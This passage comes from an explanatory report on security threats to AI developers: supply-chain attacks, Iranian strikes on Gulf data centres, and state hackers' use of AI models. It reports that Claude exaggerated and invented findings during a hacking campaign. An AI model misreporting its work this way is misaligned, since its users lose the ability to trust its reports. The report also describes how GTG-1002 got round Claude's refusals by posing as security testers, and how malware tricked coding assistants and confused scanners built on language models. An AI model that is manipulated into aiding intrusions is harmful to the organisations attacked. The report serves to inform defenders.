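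OpenAI blamed its own settings. The signing process referred to an outside component by a label that can move to a new version, instead of specifying an exact version, and it set no minimum age for new packages. Because the malicious versions were gone within three hours, a one-day waiting period would have kept them out. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a company with such a rule needs a quick way to make exceptions.

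OpenAI began to introduce a waiting period after the axios attack, but had not finished when attackers tampered with another set of packages, TanStack. Two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings downloaded the malicious code. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, the attackers stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. These repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace its certificates again. The company did not say who was responsible for the attack.

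A waiting period protects only the machines where the company has turned the setting on, just as any promise to protect works only where the company keeps it.

### Who was behind the axios attack

OpenAI's statement on axios doesn't name an attacker either. The attribution to North Korea comes from security researchers, mainly those at Google. Larsen and colleagues blame UNC1069, a "financially motivated" group with links to North Korea that has been active since at least 2018.

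Their main evidence is the backdoor, which they consider a direct successor to one that UNC1069 had used before. Both versions send the server the same unusual identifying text, check for instructions in the same way and put further malware in the same folders. Someone had also connected to the attackers' server through a commercial VPN machine that UNC1069 had used before. Many customers can share a VPN machine, but together with the similarities in the code, the connection makes a good case that UNC1069 was responsible.

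The public case that the group works for the North Korean government is much weaker. Larsen and colleagues use the word "nexus", which doesn't specify who gave the orders, and Google's chief analyst John Hultquist spoke of a "suspected North Korean threat actor" in a statement to The Hacker News (2026). Google may have better evidence from its earlier work on UNC1069. Few North Koreans have access to the open internet, so such a group would be unlikely to operate without the government's knowledge. But the published evidence on axios doesn't establish whether anyone in Pyongyang ordered the attack.

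### A criminal group that used the same method

Criminals can use the same method. In late March 2026 a group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular software projects. The projects included Trivy and Checkmarx, which programmers use to find security flaws, and LiteLLM, which connects a company's software to models from several AI providers. Google describes the group as criminal and doesn't link it to any state.

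Like the axios attackers, UNC6780 hid malicious code in trusted software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that UNC6780 used tampered packages and malicious proposals for code changes to get into the projects. It then planted a program that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that built the software. Ransomware and extortion gangs helped it make money from these credentials.

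Both campaigns used the same method, so the method alone could not identify the attacker. Google attributed only one of them to North Korea, using the malware and servers to tell them apart. The choice of target would also have been misleading, because UNC6780 attacked software made specifically for AI, whereas axios is a general tool that OpenAI happened to use.

LiteLLM is an attractive target because a machine that runs it often holds keys to several AI providers. A thief can use these keys to run models at the victim's expense. If the victim has connected a model to its internal files, the thief may also be able to use the model to search them. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September UNC6780 was writing malware that tricked AI coding assistants into running its scripts, and hiding text in its code to confuse security scanners that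 use language models.

### Money, credentials and model weights

Most of North Korea's publicly known operations against technology companies aim to make money. Meyers told Fortune that the false employees' job is "to make revenue for the weapons program". Hultquist said North Korean hackers had historically used supply-chain attacks to steal cryptocurrency. Another North Korean group, WaterPlum, poses as recruiters to infect the computers of programmers looking for work. It has made around $10.7 million, partly by emptying cryptocurrency wallets, ITPro reports.

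Stolen credentials usually serve the same purpose, but they are less specific to it. Larsen and colleagues estimate that the recent supply-chain attacks, including UNC6780's, may have put hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets into circulation. A key taken from a programmer's laptop might open a cryptocurrency account or an AI company's code repository, and the thief may not know which until he tries it.

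No attempt to copy a frontier model's weights appears in the public accounts of the remote workers or the axios attack. The theft from the defence contractor shows an interest in military technology, or at least a willingness to take it given the chance. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that frontier models remain "highly resilient to direct compromise", while the software around them can be vulnerable. Google sells such models and has an interest in describing them as secure, but the cases here fit that description.

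A thief who only wants money could still steal model weights. In one case Google's investigators handled, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release them unless it paid. Mitchell's account doesn't link those attackers to any state. North Korean workers have already threatened to release other kinds of stolen data, and an AI developer might pay far more to keep its best model off the internet. To make that threat, North Korea would need a way to get the file out, but not the chips to run the model.

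## Iran: attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a much larger AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi. AI models run in data centres like these, and security commitments that cover only hacking and theft do not address physical attacks such as drone strikes.

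### The strikes and the damage

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the drones that hit the Emirati data centres were Shahed 136s.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power and storage in regions around the world. Each region has at least three "availability zones", which are separate groups of data centres no more than 100 km apart (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). The table is based on notices AWS (2026) posted on its public status page.

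| Date in 2026 | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, about 12:30 UTC | Objects hit a data centre and start a fire. Firefighters cut the power, and the first zone goes down. | – |
| 2 March, about 06:00 UTC | A second zone loses power. Customers can't start new machines anywhere in the region. | The first zone loses power. |
| April | – | A second zone fails. |
| 30 April | AWS says the region can't reliably support customers. | AWS says the region is unavailable. |
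| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in the first zone hit. | AWS gives up on all data held only in the region. |

AWS at first reported a "localized power issue" and mentioned drones only about 36 hours after the first strike. The water firefighters used caused some of the damage. Banking and food-delivery apps in the Emirates stopped working.

In September, more than 130 services in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and AWS had restored only five in each region, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. AWS's list shows that all of the restored services are ones it runs worldwide, such as its system for directing web traffic, so counting them overstates the recovery. In mid-November, the list still marked the services hosted in the two regions as disrupted.

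AWS did not name a country in its notice about the drones, but Iranian state television said that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, had launched the attacks. This makes them state-executed on Healey's scale, and the attribution is much firmer than in most hacking cases. Iran's intended target in Bahrain is less certain. The first drone there exploded near the data centre, and Just Security notes that it may have been aimed at something else.

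Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

### What copies in other regions can restore

AWS designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone. On 1 March, the service kept working normally after the first zone failed, but errors rose sharply once the second failed. Distance between zones protects against a fire or a burst pipe, which rarely affects two places at once, but is much less effective against an army that can send drones to several zones. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, also attributes the failure to simultaneous damage to several sites.

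Customers with a recent copy of their data in another region could restart there and lose only the changes made since the copy. Most of AWS's customers in Bahrain moved out between the first strike and the loss of the second zone in April. Those who stayed and had no copy elsewhere lost their data. MongoDB, a database company that used both regions, told customers in early September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

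Companies aren't always free to keep a copy of their data abroad. The Emirates generally has strict rules on where domestic companies keep their data, but after the strikes it let some of them move data abroad. Such rules can protect data from foreign governments, but in this war they also kept it within range of Iranian drones.

The disrupted services included Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and train their own. Another region can fairly easily take over answering customers' questions if it has a copy of the model and spare chips, because each question is independent of the others. But spare capacity ran short even for ordinary computing. On 1 March, AWS warned that customers might have to wait for new machines because of high demand in the two undamaged Emirati zones.

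A large training run is much harder to move. Its chips work as one supercomputer, so losing the site stops the whole run. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue. If a developer sent one abroad every hour, it would lose at most an hour or so of calculation if the site were destroyed. But it would also need other chips to continue the run. If it lost 100,000 chips and had 50,000 similar ones elsewhere, the remaining three months of training would take about six. Replacing the lost computing power would also be expensive, as the Wall Street Journal puts the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. The Amazon sites were ordinary cloud facilities, far smaller than most AI data centres, so the strikes did not test how a developer would recover from losing a training site.

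Each copy of the weights protects the model against destruction but also gives thieves another place to steal it from.

### Threats against American companies and Stargate UAE

On 31 March, the IRGC declared 18 technology companies "legitimate targets" for their alleged support of American intelligence, communications and AI. Asia Society names Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Oracle among them and describes all 18 as American, but w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) also lists the Emirati company G42.

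G42 leads construction of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips expected to cost $30 billion. Its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The cluster is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

In a video that appeared on 3 April, the IRGC spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened "complete and utter annihilation" of Israel's energy and communications infrastructure and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders. The video then showed a satellite image of the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, captioned "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", Tom's Hardware reported. This was the first time the IRGC had singled out a specific facility, according to eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*.

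The eWeek headline leaves out a condition. Tom's Guide (2026) quotes Zolfaghari as saying that Iran would retaliate in this way if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants. The video was therefore an attempt to deter the United States by threatening an American AI project. Iran had made the threat more believable by hitting Amazon's data centres a month earlier.

### Drones, hackers and security commitments

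Iran-linked hackers have also attacked cloud systems. In April 2023, Microsoft reported that a group it linked to the Iranian government, working with a second group, had taken over an organisation's administrator accounts and deleted its servers and storage in Microsoft's cloud. The hackers had broken into the customer's systems, not Microsoft's. Such an attack can be worse for a customer than a drone strike that damages one building, because a hacker with an administrator's password may be able to delete the backups in every region.

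Cyber defences don't protect data centres from drones. AWS also has guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but AP points out that these are meant to keep out intruders, not stop missiles. RAND's security levels cover the theft of model weights, so a data centre could in principle reach SL5 and still be destroyed by drones or missiles. The security declarations that the Emirates and Bahrain signed didn't help either, because they are commitments among defenders and don't bind Iran.

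An AI company could still promise to keep tested backups and spare computing power outside a war zone. This promise to protect would work without Iran's consent. Stopping the drones requires air defences, which a company can't normally operate. The relevant promise to refrain is the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilian objects.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on targeting, but its main rules bind them as customary law. Under these rules, a data centre is a civilian object unless it meets both conditions for a military objective: its current or intended use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

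Just Security gives examples of the first condition. A data centre that analyses military intelligence or runs an army's AI systems contributes to military action, while one that only stores personnel records for park rangers does not. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough, because the building itself must serve the armed forces. Having once trained a model that an army now uses isn't enough either.

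The American armed forces use commercial clouds, including Amazon's AWS. According to Fortune (2026), several news organisations reported that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. But there is no public evidence that any military used the three data centres in the Gulf. US rules normally require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, although data takes time to travel, which is a reason to run AI close to the fighting.

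Experts' conclusions about the strikes depend largely on what they assume about the facts. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, told Euronews (2026) that the Emirati site was very likely purely civilian and that targeting it was therefore unlawful. Scholars quoted by The Intercept (2026) say that military use of a cloud can turn it into a target. Both views could be right. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that military use would raise a serious question about whether a data centre can lawfully be targeted, but does not conclude that these strikes were lawful.

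The prevailing view is that an attacker must presume an object is civilian if in doubt. Iranian state television said the IRGC had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, which counts against Iran because an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. On the public evidence, the case that the strikes were lawful is weak, though proof of secret military use could change this.

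Lawyers disagree about how the law applies when a data centre serves both soldiers and civilians. Suppose that 50 of a building's 1,000 servers analyse drone footage for an army and the other 950 run banks and clinics. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective, so the attacker needn't count the loss of the 950 servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would require the attacker to weigh that loss against the advantage of stopping the 50, and to choose a less harmful method if one is feasible. If the American armed forces did use Amazon's sites, the strikes would be easier to defend on the American view than on the ICRC's.

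Under either view, the attacker has to consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those of patients whose hospital loses its systems, but not customers' loss of access to their bank accounts. Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object", and so whether its loss counts as damage. On the ICRC's view, a cyberattack on the 50 servers could be the less harmful method, so the law of armed conflict may sometimes require an attacker to hack a data centre instead of bombing it.

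Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes data centres shared by armies and civilians as a "dual-use trap". Armies produce more data than their own servers can process, so they rent commercial ones, which endangers the civilians who use the same buildings. Armed forces must take feasible steps to reduce this danger. South Korea has a separate military data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained ones for the Pentagon. Israel argues that commercial clouds offer capabilities it couldn't get from state-owned data centres alone.

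SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, wants the law to treat data centres as off limits, and wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming lawful targets. The legal protection would be hard to sustain without those precautions, because an army could protect its targeting software by running it in the same data centre as a hospital's records.

### Whether to build large AI sites in the Gulf

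Before the war, Gulf states offered American companies plentiful capital, cheap energy and easy construction. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, told the Wall Street Journal that the war had "flipped a lot of that math on its head". Large AI data centres are hard to hide, and the Gulf sites are within 200 miles of Iran, which fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates during the war.

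Cheap energy alone is a poor reason to accept this risk. A one-gigawatt site running at full power uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so paying two cents less per kilowatt-hour saves about $175 million. If the site cost $50 billion, a 0.35 per cent annual risk of losing it would cancel out the saving.

Speed is a better argument for building in the Gulf, because a developer that can't get land, permits and power elsewhere may prefer a risky site next year to a safe one in five years. Strengthening a Gulf project could also be cheaper and faster than starting again in a less favourable place. Companies in the region also want computing nearby. Amazon and Microsoft both said in August that they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft is building one in Abu Dhabi.

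OpenAI's position is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus, where it planned to take a fifth of the capacity. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress". In November it announced a partnership with G42 and the Emirati state oil company ADNOC, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), but that agreement is about using AI in the oil business.

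The Emirates is reconsidering the campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites four people who said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering air defences, electronic jamming and underground sites, some inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to final.

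Spreading the chips across separate sites would limit the damage from one strike but make the campus less useful for training. KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* notes that separate sites need more high-speed links and are harder to run as one supercomputer. Each site can still answer customers' questions on its own. A dispersed Gulf network with copies abroad is therefore a reasonable way to serve the region, but a single huge training cluster would be much riskier.

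Iran's government presents the danger as the Emirates' own fault. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) argues that hosting American forces made the campus a target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack. But moving the campus away from the base would not remove the threat, since Zolfaghari's warning covered companies with American shareholders anywhere in the region. Construction of the first phase is continuing at the site, and in late October the first 200 megawatts were still due to come online in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

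## State groups that use AI models for hacking

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Google has described how hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea use AI models, mainly for research, coding and deception. These groups didn't have to steal a model, because an ordinary account is often enough. Anyone with suitable chips can also download and run a free model that is only a few months behind the best.

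### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers got into only a handful of them. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly reports at least 30 breaches. SC Media estimates a success rate of 10 to 17 per cent, which would be three to five organisations.

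The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programmers that works as an agent. In an agent, the model chooses a step, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. The group built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools, most of them free, and divided each break-in into small tasks. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel, looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data.

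Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences. Each task also looked harmless by itself. Genuine security testers send very similar requests, so a model that refused them all would be of little use to defenders.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They chose the target, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human review took two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was at most about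 14 per cent in either task.

These figures seem to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this part, which was the hardest. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Claude therefore let a few skilled hackers do the work of a larger team, rather than letting an unskilled person do it.

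Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results. A false password is easy to catch by trying it, but recognising a worthless document may take an expert. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

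The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Over ten days, Anthropic's investigators banned accounts as they found them and notified victims and the authorities. But some break-ins had already succeeded, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic also saw signs that the hackers had passed their access on to other teams.

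### The missing evidence

Anthropic didn't name the organisations, explain in its report how it had identified the hackers, or publish their prompts or code. It also left out indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers, which other organisations could have looked for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this and said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that existing defences can detect them.

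Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but shared the concern about transparency. She wrote that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that other researchers doubted the figure for Claude's share of the work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. He meant that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would favour it over its competitors.

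Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them to the public. This is reasonable for the organisations that received them, but nobody else can check the account. He largely agreed with the critics about autonomy, and said that the operation was "not fully automatic".

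LeCun's charge is about Anthropic's motives, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that the attack didn't happen. Anthropic also published details that make the campaign less impressive, including that few break-ins succeeded and that Claude made things up. Some independent evidence indicates that such an attack was feasible. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University built a similar framework that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

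The link to China is harder to assess. Klein said that the servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, but office hours are easy to imitate. The overlapping servers could be much better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the evidence for the overlap, and Klein said there was more that he could not disclose. SC Media noted at the time that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. The term "state-sponsored" could also describe several steps on Healey's scale.

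The day after the disclosure, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report. He criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The public evidence makes it fairly credible that an AI-assisted campaign took place, but the claim that China was responsible relies on Anthropic's word.

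Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in private. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. This is possible, but the hackers disguised their work as security testing. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the models they could run themselves, and that they didn't much mind losing the accounts.

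### Later cases

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a longer report on operations it had disrupted since December. In many of them, people acted more as overseers than as hands-on operators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

One case involves a Russian-speaking operator whose group Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers who broke into Microsoft's email. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more than 20 targets, mostly governments, defence organisations and drone companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Defenders have long relied on recognising known malicious code, which forces attackers to spend time and money replacing it. Attackers who can automate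 the replacement save much of that time and money.

In July, Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Its account supports Anthropic's description of that method but doesn't establish what Claude did.

In another case, Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock, and one automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in a month. The group also collected public material on foreign armed forces that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But it limited its hands-on break-ins to victims inside China, which would be strange for a foreign espionage unit. Anthropic doesn't say that the government directed the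 group.

Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. If students can run an operation that once needed a government's resources, investigators have to depend more on other clues, such as the servers used, the targets chosen and the attackers' mistakes.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions further cases tied to Iran and Yemen. Microsoft also reported in 2025 that all four states had significantly increased their use of AI to organise cyberattacks on the United States and to deceive people online, according to The Star. In February 2025, OpenAI said that a Chinese security operation had built an AI tool to monitor anti-Chinese posts on Western social media.

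### Google's findings on the four states

Google can see how people use its Gemini models, and its investigators also examine break-ins and malware that may involve other companies' models. The table combines Google Threat Intelligence Group's February and May 2026 reports with Mitchell's account of Google's September report.

| Country | February and May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | researching people in Pakistan and separatist groups; planning tests of US targets for weaknesses; writing and correcting code | designing systems to find and exploit weaknesses automatically |
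| Russia | propaganda and political satire; malware padded with harmless AI-written code | bots that search Telegram channels for information of interest to the authorities |
| Iran | finding email addresses; inventing a believable reason to contact a target; translation; correcting malware | creating false personas and drafting political messages |
| North Korea | researching defence and security companies, including jobs and salaries, to pose as recruiters; analysing known software flaws in bulk | – |

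Much of what state hacking groups do with AI models is ordinary office work. A North Korean hacker preparing to impersonate a recruiter might ask about salaries at a defence company, but so might any job applicant, which makes the hacker difficult for Google to recognise. Other uses are more specialised. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test code that exploits them, work that Google Threat Intelligence Group considers impractical to manage without AI.

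Gemini refused some requests. The Chinese group UNC795 used it several days a week but triggered its safety systems when trying to create prohibited tools. Other groups used cover stories like GTG-1002's. APT31, also Chinese, posed as a security researcher trying out a testing tool.

In February and May, Google judged that AI had not given influence operations any "breakthrough capabilities". It had seen propagandists ask Gemini for articles and images but hadn't found the results in circulation. According to Mitchell, the September report still described no major leap, although AI had made translating, writing and creating personas more productive. Google had also seen no successful use of interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign.

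This is plausible because propagandists seldom lack material. The Pravda network, for instance, has plenty of articles but hardly any readers, so writing articles faster wouldn't solve its main problem. But AI can make a deception more convincing even if it doesn't enlarge the audience. A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload appears to have cloned the voices of real journalists for its videos.

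Google's view of hacking with AI changed during the year. In February, three months after Anthropic had called GTG-1002 a "fundamental shift", Google still saw no breakthrough among state hackers. By May it had found a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology company. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its next report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Newsroom America reported that month that Google had described a fully automated attack, in which AI both found and exploited the flaws. Such an attack would be more automated than the GTG-1002 attacks, in which human operators approved each important step, but Newsroom America's brief item doesn't identify the attackers or link them to a state.

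### What AI companies cannot see

An AI company can monitor the models it runs on its own servers, but not what someone does with a model on a private machine. Its reports therefore have a detection bias, because they describe only the misuse that the company could observe and managed to catch.

Suppose state hackers carry out 100 AI-assisted operations in a year, 60 through American companies' services and 40 on their own machines. If the companies catch half of the 60, they report 30. The next year, the most careful hackers move 20 operations to their own machines, and the companies, still catching half of those on their services, report 20. Reported misuse has fallen by a third, although the number of operations has not changed.

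The bias also affects the reports' evidence on hackers' methods. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, writes that 67.3 per cent of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data had used AI to write malware. The data covers only accounts whose misuse Anthropic found, so the figure may not be typical of hackers in general. The firm warns that more sophisticated hackers may choose open-source models or other providers. Google says it acted against some state groups because of failures in the groups' own security, which suggests that the groups in its reports are more careless than average.

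However, not every capable group has moved to private models. The group linked to Midnight Blizzard was still using Claude in 2026, even though Anthropic had exposed GTG-1002.

A company can also see the activity without knowing who is responsible, because when hackers use a stolen access key, the logs show the customer it belongs to. Even a Chinese company's service may offer less privacy than its users expect. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, and that one of these customers, probably affiliated with China's army, had submitted surveillance footage of a person (CyberScoop, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*).

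Evidence from victims and malware can partly correct the bias. In May, Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit, which Google believed had been developed with help from an AI model, though probably not Gemini. The code had the tidy, explanatory style of a textbook and included an invented severity score. But a hacker can remove such traces, and good AI-written code may look the same as a programmer's.

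### Whether states need to steal models

A hostile state can misuse a powerful model without stealing it, though some people who argue for protecting model weights say otherwise. In the cases above, GTG-1002 used Claude without taking its weights, and criminals paid for their attacks with stolen access keys.

A state that wants privacy can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Like a stolen copy, it runs without a provider's oversight. Its user can also train away any refusals, so hackers don't need to pretend they are testing security. They still need chips to run the model, but fewer than a provider needs to serve millions of customers.

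State-linked hackers already use open-weight models. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* summarises Google findings from November 2025 about malware that calls an AI model while running. It links this malware to Russia's APT28 and to UNC1069, the North Korea-linked group that Google blames for the axios attack. The models used include Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder. These findings don't show that either group ran a model on its own machines, but both could have downloaded Qwen for free.

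In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If a seven-month lag also applied to the Claude model that GTG-1002 used in September 2025, a group with enough chips could have run a similar campaign on a downloaded model by about April 2026. A model that does well in tests may still be worse at keeping a long operation going, so the real delay could be longer.

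The short lag before open-weight models catch up makes stolen weights much less valuable to a hacker. If thieves copy a model on its release day and take a month to get it running, and open-weight models catch up after four to seven months, the thieves have an advantage for three to six months. To get it, they must break into a well-defended company and risk exposing methods they could have used elsewhere. Compared with a rented model, a stolen one also offers privacy and freedom from refusals, but hackers can get both from a free open-weight model.

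A few months' lead can still matter a great deal if the new model finds flaws that older ones miss. A thief could use it to break into thousands of networks before software makers find and fix those flaws. By the time an open-weight model catches up, many of the fixes will be available, but the thief may already have left hidden ways back into the networks. A state that expects a war or crisis within those months would have even more reason to want the better model.

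Theft is also more attractive when a developer restricts access to a model with strong hacking skills, because a state can neither rent nor download it. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, but at least some attackers are evidently willing to break in to get a model a few months early. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of accessing a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group stole access keys from at least one AI vendor but never reached the model.

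The lag could also grow if Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights or American developers get better at preventing distillation. Stolen weights would then keep their value for longer. Even a short lag does little to reduce other motives for theft, such as a rival developer's interest in algorithmic secrets.

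## What AI developers promise about security, and against whom

Leading AI developers promise to protect their model weights from criminals and from most of their own staff, but hardly any promise to stop an intelligence agency determined to steal them. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company keeps its promises. The European Union is the main exception to this voluntary approach, because its AI Act legally requires adequate security from developers of the most capable models.

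### The public record of stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

Weights had leaked before then. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA models online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked an early version of one of Mistral's models. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so the Mistral leak didn't require a break-in, and the Meta leak probably didn't either.

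In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that thefts of companies' own AI models, research, source code and prompts had increased in the second quarter of the year. One victim was the healthcare organisation whose attackers demanded a ransom for its proprietary model. Extortionists took source code, prompts and model scripts from another victim, a company that generates media with AI, according to @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese summary of the findings. Thieves evidently consider AI models worth stealing, but neither case is a known theft of a frontier model's weights.

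The lack of a publicly known theft of frontier model weights is weak evidence that none has happened, because victims and governments may keep a theft quiet. If thieves had copied frontier weights three times, and each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public, the chance that all three stayed secret would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. For ten thefts it would be about 11 per cent. The one in five is a guess, but any similar figure would still make the lack of known cases reasonable evidence against a long series of thefts and very little evidence against one or two.

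Bengio and colleagues describe research into ways of telling whether one model derives from another. These methods might expose a thief who sold or published a stolen model, but not an intelligence agency that kept it to itself.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. The table shows which attacker each of the report's five security levels should stop, and RAND's rough estimate of what that attacker can spend on one operation. The measures listed are examples, and each level also requires the measures from the levels below it.

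| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 | software updates, sensible password rules |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 | multi-factor authentication, encrypted storage, company-managed devices |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates, insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million | few copies of the weights, few people with access, monitoring of staff who have it, simulated attacks |
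| SL4 | leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | isolated systems for the weights, encryption even while the model is running |
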